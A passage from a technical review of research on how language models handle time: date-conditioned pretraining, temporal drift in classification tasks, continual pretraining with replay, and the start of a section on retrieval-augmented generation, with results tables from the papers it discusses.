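3. The software blanks out some of the ordinary words, as in normal BERT training, and the model predicts them from the remaining words and the date.
4. Separately, the software selects the date token with a probability that the researchers set. A selected date token becomes a blank 80% of the time, a random other date 10% of the time, and stays as it is 10% of the time. The model has to predict the correct date.

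The model therefore learns two kinds of probability, where t is the date and w₁ to wₙ are the words:

for a word: p(wᵢ | t, all the other words)

for the date: p(t | w₁, …, wₙ)

TempoBERT can date a sentence by filling in a blank placed in front of it. Rosin and colleagues tested this on *New York Times* sentences from 1981 to 2020. TempoBERT chose the right decade out of four 52.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the right year out of forty 9.2% of the time, compared with 2.5%. Without step 4, its decade accuracy was 32.4%. An ordinary BERT fine-tuned for this task did about as well as TempoBERT, at 53.1% and 9.7%. Both results suggest that a single sentence contains little evidence of its year, which is part of the reason a model trained on undated text has so much trouble placing facts in time.

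The main test was on changes in word meaning. "Awful", for example, once meant something like "awe-inspiring". The task is to rank a list of words by how much their meaning has changed between two periods and to compare the ranking with one based on human ratings. TempoBERT offers a neat way to do it. For each word w, the researchers collected a set of sentences S that contain it, up to 200 from each period, and asked the model to date every sentence s:

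score(w) = (1/|S|) Σ |p₁(s) − p₂(s)|

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model assigns to the earlier and later periods. If the sentences containing a word could have come from either period, the two probabilities are close and the score is near 0. If the model can easily distinguish the old sentences from the new ones, the word's use has probably changed.

This worked well on posts from a Reddit forum for Liverpool football fans, where members had rated 97 words for change between 2011–13 and 2017. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. It worked badly on English texts from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010, because writing style has changed so much in 150 years that it shows which century almost any sentence comes from, whichever word is being studied. Comparing the model's internal representations of the word in the two periods gave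 better results for those texts.

### Temporal attention: putting the date into the formula

Rosin and Radinsky then left the text alone and changed the attention calculation. In the standard form, Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, holding the queries, keys and values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here QKᵀ holds the scores, d is the length of each query, and softmax is the step that turns scores into weights. The new version brings in the date in three steps. The model first learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each period. It then makes a table with one row per token, in which each row is the vector for the period of that token. Normally all the words in a text share one date, so the rows are the same. Finally it multiplies this table by a new set of learned weights, which gives a table T of the same shape as Q, and puts T into the score:

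TemporalAttention(Q, K, V, T) = softmax(Q (TᵀT / ‖T‖) Kᵀ / √d) V

‖T‖ is the overall size of T, and dividing by it stops the scores from becoming too large.

A date prefix adds one token to the text, so the date enters the attention result as one extra term in a sum. Temporal attention instead uses the date to multiply every term, which adds about 7 million weights to a BERT model of 110 million.

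There is an oddity in the mathematics. The paper also gives the score for a single pair of tokens i and j, leaving out √d:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ)(tᵢ · tⱼ) / ‖T‖

This doesn't follow from the formula above. In the version for pairs, when all the words share one date, the date multiplies all their scores by the same number, which makes attention sharper or more even without changing the order of the weights. Multiplying out the formula with the full tables gives a score proportional to (qᵢ · t)(t · kⱼ). This effect is much stronger, because a query and a key match only as far as both line up with the date's vector. The paper describes its mechanism as learning "a scaling factor" for each pair of time points, which fits the version for pairs.

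Rosin and Radinsky tested temporal attention only on changes in word meaning, in English, Latin and German. It beat every earlier method they compared, including TempoBERT. Smaller models did better. In English, the rank correlation was 0.52 for the full-size model, 0.58 for one with about a quarter of the parameters, and 0.63 for one with 4%. This is the reverse of the T5 results on facts, perhaps because a model does not need to store much to detect that a word's use has changed. Adding a date prefix to temporal attention helped in English but hurt in Latin and German.

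These tests are small. The English one has only 37 words, so by the usual approximation a correlation of 0.52 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, and TempoBERT's 0.47 is well inside that range. Neither method was tested on who holds which office in which year, so they add little to the evidence on time-sensitive facts.

### BiTimeBERT

*BiTimeBERT* (Wang, Jatowt and colleagues, 2023) used both an article's publication date and the dates mentioned in its text. It continued BERT's training on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, with two tasks. The first masks 30% of the time expressions, such as "1993" or "last December", for the model to fill in before masking any other words, which gives the model more practice with dates. In the second, the model predicts the month when an article appeared. Users can't ask BiTimeBERT to answer as of a given year,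 because the model only predicts the publication date and never receives it as input.

It did much better than ordinary BERT at dating texts and events. After fine-tuning, it identified the publication year of *New York Times* articles 58.7% of the time, against 35.0% for BERT, and the month 31.1% of the time, against 2.6%. Given a short description of an event, it picked the right year out of 21 in 31.9% of cases, against 21.7% for BERT. Its lead was smaller on single sentences, where it got the year right 12.5% of the time, against 10.0% for BERT.

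The table compares the three models on changes in word meaning, measured by rank correlation with human ratings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A dash means the papers report no result.

| Model | Liverpool forum, 2011–2017 | English, 1810–2010 | Latin | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempoBERT | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Temporal attention | – | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| BiTimeBERT | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

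### Date prefixes since 2025

Adding a date prefix takes little work and needs no change to the model, but between 2025 and late 2026 no developer appears to have published a large language model pretrained with a date on each document. Groups that wanted models to keep track of time chose other methods. Fabre and colleagues trained their models on web text in date order, *TiMoE* proposed separate parts of a model for separate periods, and *DatedGPT* (2026) is a set of twelve models, each with its own cutoff year. A user can also write "in 2018" in a question to any model, but the answer then depends on the links between years and facts that the model learned from undated text.

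One obstacle is that most web documents lack reliable dates, as Rosin and colleagues noted in 2022. CustomNews was an easy case because news sites nearly always date their articles.

Some researchers have put other labels in front of pretraining text, mainly to make training faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before it for the first 90% of training, then using plain documents for the last 10% so that the finished model also works without the label. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test scores an ordinary model reached after 100 billion. Labels for the topic or quality of a page made no noticeable difference to speed. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that labels speed up training only when they are fine-grained.

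A web corpus covers only a few dozen years, so a year is a very coarse label, and a developer looking for faster training has little reason to add it. However, the tests in these papers measured general ability, which a date prefix is not meant to improve. Full web addresses on news sites often contain a date, so some of these models may have been trained with date prefixes on part of their text by accident.

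Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with them became worse at inferring a text's hidden traits from a short passage. This could be a problem for dates, because if a prefix always supplies the year, training does less to teach the model to infer it from the words, and most people's questions come with no prefix. The software around the model would have to add one, and the correct year, the current one, would be one the model never saw in training.

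The closest recent experiment is Zhao and Zhu's *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026). They generated biographies of at least 25,000 imaginary people whose employers, cities and fields of study change between 2000 and 2024. They then trained small models, of 110 to 682 million parameters, from scratch on these biographies, with and without a date phrase such as "In 2010," in front of each record, and with the records in shuffled or date order.

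They also worked out how much a date should help. The lowest loss a model can reach without the year, minus the lowest loss it can reach with the year, equals the mutual information between the year and the answer, once the person and the type of fact are known:

loss without year − loss with year = MI(answer; year | fact)

In the earlier example of the agency, including the year reduced the loss from 0.67 nats to 0. In shuffled training, records from different years appear together with conflicting answers, and the model has to use the year to tell them apart. When the records came in date order, the measured benefit of including the year was close to zero. A person's job rarely changes from one record to the next, so a model can do well by giving the latest answer and ignoring the year.

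The model trained on shuffled, dated records answered questions about 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020 well, even during its first pass through the data, while the model trained on the same records in date order did well only on the period it had just been trained on. A date prefix seems to need shuffled training, so it is more an alternative to date-ordered training than an addition to it.

The results also support the updating test from 2021. Replacing a person's latest employer or other detail in a shuffled model with 110 million parameters took 88 training steps without dates and 73 with them. At 682 million parameters, it took 118 and 87.5 steps, respectively. The comparison is imperfect because the new fact carried a date in only one case.

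Zhao and Zhu also briefly continued pretraining a much larger model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on dated records, with older records shuffled and recent ones in date order. The model's accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. This shows that a modern model can learn from dated records quickly, but the experiment didn't include a run on the same records without dates, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the date prefix.

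## 2021–2026: Whether old models fail at ordinary language tasks

The answers to many language tasks don't depend on the date, unlike the answer to who coaches a team. A review that praised the food in 2014 is still positive. For tasks like sorting reviews or finding names in text, researchers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on labelled data, which is text paired with the right answers. Since 2021 they have disagreed about whether old models do worse at such tasks on new text, and whether pretraining on newer text helps.

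Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up three dates. The pretraining date is when the raw text the model first learned from was written, the labelled-data date is when the fine-tuning texts were written, and the test date is when the texts the model has to handle were written. A company might take a model pretrained on text up to 2023, fine-tune it on customer emails from 2024 and run it on emails from 2026. The newest pretraining text is then three years old, and the labelled data is two years old. Updating the pretraining takes fresh raw text, which is cheap, but updating the labelled data usually means paying people to label new examples.

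### Guessing a Reddit forum

Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, varied the dates of the pretraining and labelled data separately. They divided Reddit comments from March 2017 to February 2020 into 36 monthly sets. Each set had a million unlabelled comments from two news forums and 25,000 comments from five political forums, including forums for Trump supporters, libertarians and the far left. The task was to guess which political forum a comment came from. Random guessing would score an F1 of 20, averaged over the five forums on a scale of 0 to 100.

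The researchers first continued BERT's pretraining separately on news comments from each of 36 months, producing 36 models, and tested how well each filled in blanked-out words in every month's political comments. The best model for each test month was always the one trained on comments from that month. Its pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity for models that fill in blanks, was on average 1.03% lower than a control's trained on comments from all 36 months. The subject of the text mattered far more than its date, since training on a million news comments from mixed months cut pseudo-perplexity from 19.54 to 8.36.

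They then combined the kinds of pretraining with 20,000 labelled comments, taken either from all months or from the test month only. The table gives average F1.

| Continued pretraining | Labels from all months | Labels from the test month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.21 | 45.41 |
| News comments from all months | 43.84 | 46.02 |
| News comments from the test month | 43.81 | 46.12 |

Labels from the right month added about 2.2 points, while raw text from the right month added almost nothing. Even with only 2,000 labelled comments, matching the month of the raw text changed F1 by between −0.1 and +0.2 points.

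The month-specific models had learned the news. Names made up under 5% of the tokens in the word-prediction test but accounted for 37% of the improvement, and the biggest gains came on names such as "Kavanaugh", which appeared in 107 of 5,000 political comments in September 2018. But all five forums were discussing Kavanaugh, so recognising the name didn't help a model tell the forums apart. The forums differed in how people wrote about the news. When Trump fired Rex Tillerson, one user in a liberal-leaning forum expressed sympathy and one in the Trump forum insulted him. A model learns little about such differences from comments in news forums.

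### Eight tasks and two kinds of update

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, tried eight tasks on tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on labelled data from one period at a time. Like Lazaridou and colleagues, they compared models on the same test set. Their measure starts from this difference:

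D(t′→t) = −(S(t′→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t′ − t)

S(t′→t) is the score of a model fine-tuned on labelled data from period t′ and tested on data from period t. The last factor makes D negative when the labels are older than the test data and positive when they are newer. A straight line fitted to the D values therefore slopes upwards if a mismatch in either direction lowers the score, and its slope is the number of points lost per step in time.

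The loss was 7.72 points for predicting the party of the politician who wrote a tweet and about 5.5 for predicting which of three publishers ran an article. It was 1.38 for summarising news, 0.96 for classifying names in tweets as people, places or organisations, and 0.26, too small to distinguish from zero, for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. The losses on the two Twitter tasks differ widely, so fast-changing text alone does not make an old model fail.

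Luu and colleagues also continued GPT-2's pretraining on either the oldest or the newest raw text in each collection. The table shows F1 on the newest test period, which is 2020 for the politicians' tweets and 2010–2016 for scientific abstracts. In the abstracts task, the model sorts technical terms into types such as "method" or "metric".

| Continued pretraining | Tweets, labels from 2015 | Tweets, labels from 2020 | Abstracts, labels from 1980–1999 | Abstracts, labels from 2010–2016 |
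|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 78.0 | 57.2 | 72.5 |
| Oldest text | 47.5 | 76.9 | 66.4 | 75.0 |
| Newest text | 50.8 | 78.3 | 66.8 | 76.0 |

New labels raised scores on the tweets by about 30 points, while using the newest raw text instead of the oldest raised them by 1 to 3 points. With old labels, pretraining on scientific text added about 9 points on the abstracts, and text from the 1980s and 1990s helped about as much as text from the 2010s.

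The party task is an extreme case, with a score of 48.4, about what a coin toss would get. Changing language is only part of the reason. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A model fine-tuned on the 2015 tweets had learned to favour "Republican" when the text was unclear. Complaints about the president also probably suggested a Republican author in 2015 and a Democratic one in 2020. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in the language from changes in the task itself.

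### Old models whose scores went up

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) seem to contradict this in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*. They chose four tasks whose right answers do not depend on the date and found that models built on pretrained representations need not get worse over time.

They measured deterioration by keeping a fine-tuned model fixed and testing it on later and later text. They measured adaptation by keeping the test fixed and fine-tuning on more recent labels. The table shows F1 for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

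| Task | Oldest labels, next period | Oldest labels, last period | Most recent labels, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Restoring capital letters in *New York Times* text, 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Subject area of *New York Times* articles, 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

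On the tweets and the reviews, the old model scored higher on the last period than on the first, but the test periods were not equally hard. Every RoBERTa model scored 68 or 69 on tweets from 2018 and between 78 and 80 on tweets from 2019, whichever year its labels came from. Luu and colleagues designed their measure to remove the effect of such differences in difficulty.

Both results can be right. A shop that fine-tuned a review classifier on the oldest Amazon reviews would have seen its score rise from 69.9 to 73.9 and might have concluded that nothing was wrong, although recent labels would have given it 78.9. Agarwal and Nenkova found that newer labels helped on all four tasks, which agrees with Luu and colleagues.

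Pretraining itself gave models a lot of protection against decline over time. When the researchers fine-tuned a network that started from random word representations, its score fell from 21.8 to 10.1 for finding names and from 59.7 to 48.0 for identifying subject areas between the first and last test periods. They could not determine how much the date of the pretraining text mattered, because RoBERTa's overlapped with all of their test periods. GloVe and ELMo, two older sets of word representations, were trained on text from before 2016, and classifiers built on them still did well on Amazon reviews from 2016 to 2018. A clean test would require pretraining the same model on text from different periods, which the researchers lacked the resources to do.

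### Twitter models updated every quarter

Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, came closer to such a test by releasing a series of Twitter models whose training data ended on known dates. They continued RoBERTa's pretraining on 90 million tweets, nearly all from 2018 and 2019, and then updated the model every three months with 4.2 million new tweets.

On tweets from the last quarter of 2021, the model whose training ended in early 2020 had a pseudo-perplexity of 5.14, against 4.46 for the up-to-date one. Given the sentence "Looking forward to watching ___ Game tonight!", only the newest model's first guess was "Squid", after the Korean series that came out that autumn. The newer models had also seen more tweets, but a control trained on double the usual number of tweets from the third quarter of 2021 closed only about 30% of the gap between the third-quarter and fourth-quarter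 models, so most of that improvement came from recency.

The models were also tested on seven tweet classification tasks. All of those tweets date from 2018 or earlier, so the results cannot show whether pretraining on recent data helps with new tweets. The 2021 model averaged 66.2 and the 2019 model 63.8, and almost all of the difference came from one task, irony detection.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, tested this directly on ten models whose pretraining text ended between February 2019 and December 2022, including five from the quarterly-update project. They fine-tuned each model once on labelled tweets from before the test period and once on an equally large mix of earlier tweets and tweets from the test period. Fine-tuning only on earlier tweets lowered scores by an average of 4.5 points on detecting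 hate speech, 2.4 on finding names, 1.7 on working out which person or thing a name refers to, and 0.8 on sorting tweets by topic. It did not lower scores on judging sentiment.

Pretraining on tweets from the test period did not consistently reduce how much models gained from the new labels, although it should have if fresh pretraining repaired the damage. The relative gains were 3.5% for models pretrained on those tweets and 3.8% for the others on finding names, 2.1% and 1.9% on identifying what a name refers to, and 2.0% and 0.6% on topics.

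The hate speech result has little to do with years passing, because the training tweets ran up to 3 March 2015 and the test tweets covered the next eleven days. Many of them were about contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television show. Training on some tweets from those days made the rest easier to judge because the model had seen comments about the same contestants. The proportion of hateful tweets had also changed, and the average relative gain from new labels fell from 5.2% to 3.1% when the proportions were equalized.

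### Sorting the results by date

The table groups these results by which date the researchers moved.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test date | Pretraining and labels | Agarwal and Nenkova: RoBERTa's scores rose on two tasks and fell on two |
| Labelled-data date | Pretraining and test | Newer labels helped. Röttger and Pierrehumbert: 1 to 2 points. Luu and colleagues: 9 to 30 points on tweets and abstracts. Agarwal and Nenkova: 1 to 8 points. Ushio and Camacho-Collados: 0 to 4.5 points |
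| Pretraining date | Labels and test | Röttger and Pierrehumbert: no clear effect. Luu and colleagues: 0.4 to 3.3 points on tweets and abstracts. Ushio and Camacho-Collados: no clear relation |
| Pretraining date, with no labels | Test, scored on word prediction | Newer text helped. Röttger and Pierrehumbert: 1% lower pseudo-perplexity. Loureiro and colleagues: 13% lower after almost two years |

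Researchers who find that old models fail on new text have mostly measured the effect of old labelled examples or how well the models predict words, while those who find that old models hold up have mostly compared raw scores on tests of varying difficulty. In a classification task, the model learns from labelled examples which words go with which answer, and that link goes out of date. The other information it needs is usually in the text it is given, as in the reading comprehension test that Lazaridou and colleagues ran.

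Raw text from the test period made little difference, but the models tested were only a few years old, and a much older one might benefit more. The models were also small by 2026 standards. None of the experiments covers people who ask a chatbot to sort tweets without giving it any examples, and who therefore have no labelled data of their own to refresh.

### Words that change their meaning

A model can also become outdated because the language changes, even if the facts stay the same. In *Beyond Perplexity*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Luden (2023) argues that researchers had mostly blamed outdated facts for the decline of language models and paid too little attention to changes in word meanings.

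Luden fine-tuned a T5 model to define a word as used in a given sentence. The comparison used sentences from Twitter and Reddit, half from the period of T5's pretraining and half from later. Software that detects changes in meaning helped to pick out words with stable meanings, words with changed meanings and new words. People then judged the definitions. This task differs from those of Agarwal and Nenkova because the right definition of a word can depend on when someone wrote it.

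The definitions were worse for the later sentences. The journal version, *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), reports that the decline was larger for words that had changed than for stable ones, and that new words did significantly worse still. The quality of the definitions did not correlate with the model's loss or pseudo-perplexity on the same sentences, so a model can predict a sentence well and still define a word in it badly. Monitoring a model's age by its perplexity could therefore miss this decline. The Reddit experiment showed the opposite problem, since better word prediction there brought no benefit on the task.

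### Dutch from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries

Röttger and Pierrehumbert expected the pretraining date to matter more over decades or centuries. Verkijk, Vossen and Sommerauer (2025) studied a gap of that size in *Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better*. Their texts come from the archives of the Dutch East India Company, and the task was to mark the words that refer to events, such as a ship leaving or a mutiny. Historians had labelled 107 pages from 15 documents.

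The researchers fine-tuned six existing models on 14 of the documents and tested them on the remaining one, rotating through all 15. They repeated each run with five random starting points, for a total of 450 fine-tuned models. They also pretrained their own model, GloBERTise, on the archive alone. The fine-tuning and test documents came from the same archive, so for most of the models only the pretraining text was from the wrong period.

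| Model | Pretraining text | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloBERTise | The archive only, 6 GB | 117 million | 0.56 |
| mBERT | Wikipedia in many languages | 179 million | 0.50 |
| GysBERT | Dutch from 1500 to 1950 | 110 million | 0.49 |
| GysBERT-v2 | The same, plus the archive | 110 million | 0.48 |
| XLM-R | Web text in many languages, 2.5 TB | 279 million | 0.46 |
| BERTje | Modern Dutch, 12 GB | 109 million | 0.45 |
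| RobBERT | Modern Dutch, 39 GB | 117 million | 0.45 |

A model pretrained on text from the archive, using a single graphics processor, beat one pretrained on about 400 times as much text. But age is only one way the archive differs from the larger model's text. It also has inconsistent spelling, handwriting-recognition errors and a trading company's vocabulary. GysBERT was pretrained on Dutch from the right centuries, mostly newspapers, books and literature, and did no better than mBERT. Adding the archive to GysBERT's pretraining text did not help either, and Verkijk and colleagues could not explain why.

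The claim about size is weaker than the title suggests. It rests mainly on XLM-R doing worse than the smaller mBERT, but the two models also differ in how they split up words and what they were trained to predict. No chatbots were tested. Agarwal and Nenkova made a cleaner comparison, using versions of BERT and RoBERTa in different sizes. On most tasks, the larger versions' performance declined less over time and improved less with newly labeled data.

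### Adapting without new labels

Self-labelling avoids the cost of new human labels. A model fine-tuned on old examples labels the new texts, and a second model trains on both the old examples and the newly labelled ones. Agarwal and Nenkova found that this helped on all three tasks they tried. With BERT, self-labelling added an average of 2.3 points on finding names in tweets, while training on new human labels instead of old ones added 1.1, although the self-labelled model had more examples to learn from. Human labels were much better for the other two tasks, adding 4.7 points on sentiment and 9.4 on subject areas, compared with 1.6 and 1.1 from self-labelling.

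Liu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, propose reusing the old labels instead. Their method, KARITA, works in four steps:

1. It picks out new texts that look unlike the old ones, because the model is unsure about them, because the model's internal representation of them is unusual, or because they contain technical terms that were rare in the old texts.
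2. For each of these, it retrieves the three most similar old examples, whose labels are known.
3. It replaces terms in the old examples with synonyms from specialist thesauri and, except for medical records, from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. An old text keeps its label but gets different vocabulary.
4. It trains the model further on the altered examples.

They tested KARITA on assigning diagnosis codes to hospital notes (2008–2019), subjects to European Union laws (1958–2016) and research areas to computer science abstracts (1991–2025). The table shows F1 on the later texts, pooled over all labels.

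| Training | Hospital notes | EU laws | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels only | 52.86 | 64.48 | 45.85 |
| Old labels and self-labelling | 52.34 | 62.42 | 45.95 |
| KARITA | 63.95 | 73.71 | 61.55 |
| Labels from the later period | 76.66 | 86.10 | 72.18 |

KARITA closed between 43% and 60% of the gap to a model trained on fresh labels. Self-labelling did not help here, perhaps because the old model made so many mistakes that its labels mostly repeated them.

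It is less clear which part of KARITA produces the gains. Without the synonyms, the score fell by only 0.5 to 2.3 points. On a measure that weights rare and common labels equally, the loss was larger for the hospital notes (4.0 points) and the abstracts (6.1), but not for the EU laws (1.6). On the hospital notes, choosing new texts at random instead of picking unusual ones kept about 9 of the 11 points gained. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training longer on old examples, but the comparison did not include a model that did only that.

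The method also depends on new texts having old counterparts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not handle entirely new concepts or labels whose definitions have changed, so someone still has to label new examples in those cases.

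## 2022–2026: Supplying new facts to an old model

Training on newly labeled examples can teach a model to classify this year's reviews, but it doesn't supply new facts, such as who took office last month. Developers can give a finished model new facts by continuing to pretrain it on newer raw text, which changes its weights. They can also leave the weights unchanged and put current documents in the prompt when someone asks a question, as chatbots with web search do. Retraining from scratch on a fresh snapshot also works, but it is so expensive that researchers mostly use it as a baseline for evaluating the cheaper methods.

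### Forgetting and replay

The 2021 experiments on updating models had already encountered forgetting. Continued pretraining minimizes the loss only on the new text, but it changes the same weights that store the rest of the model's knowledge. An update that improves predictions about last month's news can therefore damage a fact about 1990 without raising the training loss.

The usual remedy is replay, the mixing of old text with new that Dhingra and colleagues had used. If α is again the share of new text, the loss becomes

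L = α L_new + (1 − α) L_old

and any damage to old knowledge now raises the second term.

Replay has a drawback for time-sensitive facts, as the earlier agency example shows. Suppose the old documents name A as its head 60% of the time and B 40%, and every new document names B. Training on the new text alone pushes the probability of B towards 1, which is right for today but wrong for a question about the past. If half the training text is old, the best prediction for B is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.7. If a tenth is old, it is 0.94. Replay therefore brings back some averaging of old and new facts, unless the documents carry dates, as they did in Dhingra and colleagues' updating test.

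In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), models kept a substantial amount of their earlier knowledge when replayed old text made up only 10% of the training text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that samples written by the model itself can replace the old text. In a toy test, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks on three-digit numbers one after another, and replaying its own samples eliminated forgetting. *When to Review* (2026) borrows spaced repetition from flash-card software, replaying text sooner if the model has started to predict it badly and later if the model still predicts it well.

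### The first benchmarks

*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) tested ways of updating models, using questions about the news. It has about 11 million English articles from 2007 to 2020 and some 36,000 test questions written by people and a large language model. Each question has a date in 2020 on which someone might have asked it. About half concern news from the month before that date, to measure what a model has learned, and the rest concern anything since 2007, to measure what it has forgotten.

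The researchers compared three versions of a model with 448 million parameters, all answering from memory. The first, the stale model, trained on news up to the end of 2019. The second started from the stale model and trained on each month of 2020 in turn. The third trained from scratch on everything up to the end of 2020. On the machine-written questions about recent news, their F1 scores were 18.2, 22.9 and 23.9 out of 100 respectively, so monthly updates gave about four fifths of the gain from retraining. On the questions about older news, the scores were 15.8, 14.9 and 15.0. The updated model therefore forgot very little, but all three models answered most questions wrongly, so there was little knowledge to lose.

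Each monthly update took 10,000 training steps, compared with 200,000 for retraining. Twelve updates take 120,000 steps, more than half of one retraining, so the saving is large mainly for a developer who wants a fresh model every month.

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *TemporalWiki*, studied how much text is needed to update a model. They compared monthly copies of English Wikipedia from August to December 2021 and kept only the new or altered sentences. A full copy has about 4.6 billion tokens, while a month's changes have about 350 million. They tested GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on Wikidata facts sorted into those that had changed since the previous month and those that had not.

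The table gives perplexity on the facts after the last of four updates, for November to December. The values are very high because each test item joins a subject, a relation and an object without forming a sentence.

| Training in each update | Hours per update | Unchanged facts | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None since August | 0 | 357 | 452 |
| The whole of Wikipedia | 24 | 381 | 435 |
| The month's changes | 2.5 | 392 | 365 |
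| The month's changes, with replay | 6 | 314 | 323 |
| The month's changes, with the old weights frozen and new ones added | 2 | 334 | 375 |

Training only on the changes to Wikipedia taught the model more about changed facts than training on all of Wikipedia, which included the same changes. But training only on the changes also made the model forget other facts. After the October to November update, its perplexity on unchanged facts was 465, compared with 351 for the model that had received no updates. Replay and added weights each prevented most of this forgetting, and the version with added weights took about a twelfth of the time needed to train on all of Wikipedia.

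The ranking of the methods varied from month to month, and four months is a short period. New sentences in Wikipedia also do not always contain new facts, because editors add old ones too.

### Eleven years of web crawls

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *TiC-LM*. The team, from Apple and the University of Washington, trained a model on 114 Common Crawl dumps from May 2013 to July 2024, one at a time in order of release. The training set contains 2.9 trillion tokens of English text, a tenth of what the dumps yield after cleaning.

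To make the simulation realistic, the researchers prepared each month's text without using information from later months. They removed near-duplicates only within a month. Comparing a new month with older ones would not have used future information either, but it might have removed pages where only a few key facts had changed. They followed an existing recipe for cleaning web text but left out its last step, a quality filter, because that filter had been trained on text from all the months. They also used only the first ten months to tune settings such as the learning rate.

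The main model had 3 billion parameters. It trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then on about 2.9 billion tokens from each of the 113 later months, for a total of 440 billion. For comparison, the researchers trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, on a total of 1.16 trillion tokens. Someone following that policy would always use the latest model.

The score for a model updated to month i and tested on month j is its extra loss compared with a model retrained on all months up to July 2024:

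R(i, j) = E(i, j) − E*(j)

E is the logarithm of perplexity, and E* is the same quantity for the retrained model. As in Lazaridou and colleagues' comparison, measuring against a retrained model removes differences in difficulty between months. A negative score means the updated model did better.

They tested several ways to prevent forgetting. One method gradually reduced the learning rate over the years. Elastic weight consolidation slowed changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier months. They also tested two versions of replay, which mixes text from earlier months into the training data. In one, half of each month's training text was new and the rest came equally from all earlier months. In the other, every month so far had an equal share.

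| Method | Tested on earlier months | Tested on the same month | Tested on later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New text only, shrinking steps | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Replay, half new text | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, half new text, shrinking steps | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Replay, equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
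| Retraining about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Without replaying older text, the model learned each new month best but forgot the old ones most. Adjusting the training steps or protecting weights removed only about a third of the forgetting, while replay removed nearly all of it. Giving every month an equal share of the training text left too little new material. By July 2024, the newest month made up less than 1% of the text, or roughly 26 million tokens.

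Continually updating one model on half new text with shrinking training steps practically matched the retrained series on earlier months and beat it on the other two measures, using 2.6 times less computation. That saving applies only if a developer needs the whole series. The retrained series used 1.16 trillion tokens to train seven separate models, and the last of them used only 220 billion, half as many as the continually updated model. A developer who wanted just one model in 2024 would have used less computation by training it from scratch. When the updated model was also limited to 220 billion tokens in total, it did clearly worse than the retrained series on earlier months, with an extra loss of 0.025 compared with −0.003.

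No method was best on every kind of text. Replaying old web pages hurt performance on answers from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and on the manuals of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016. Old pages contain little or nothing about PyTorch, so replaying them wastes training. Replay helped with mathematics questions and with the manuals of NumPy, an older library that appears most in the early dumps. On 22 standard tests of general ability, the retrained series averaged 50.6% and the updated models between 48.8% and 50.1%.

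Accuracy tests gave the researchers no clear signal, so the time-based results all rest on perplexity. Because a single changed name barely affects perplexity, these scores are weak evidence of whether an updated model would name the right minister. Li and colleagues suggest adding timestamps to the training documents as a next step.

Forgetting may be milder for ordinary models than for one whose training started with text from a single month of 2013. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes updating existing models from three families with web text from after their cutoffs. The models forgot little, probably because successive crawls contain many of the same pages, so the new text provides some replay. They also gained new knowledge, although gains for the Llama family were limited.

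### Giving the model current documents

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, supplies information through the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Usually, software cuts a collection of documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector that reflects its meaning. It also turns the user's question into a vector, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and puts them in the prompt with the question. Updating the system then only requires adding documents to the collection. A web search engine can replace the collection.

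In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) showed how much this could help by testing models on 500 questions. Some had answers that never change, some that change over several years, and some that change within a year. The rest contained a false assumption, such as that Novak Djokovic lost a match at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. Under the strict scoring, one wrong or outdated detail made the whole answer wrong.

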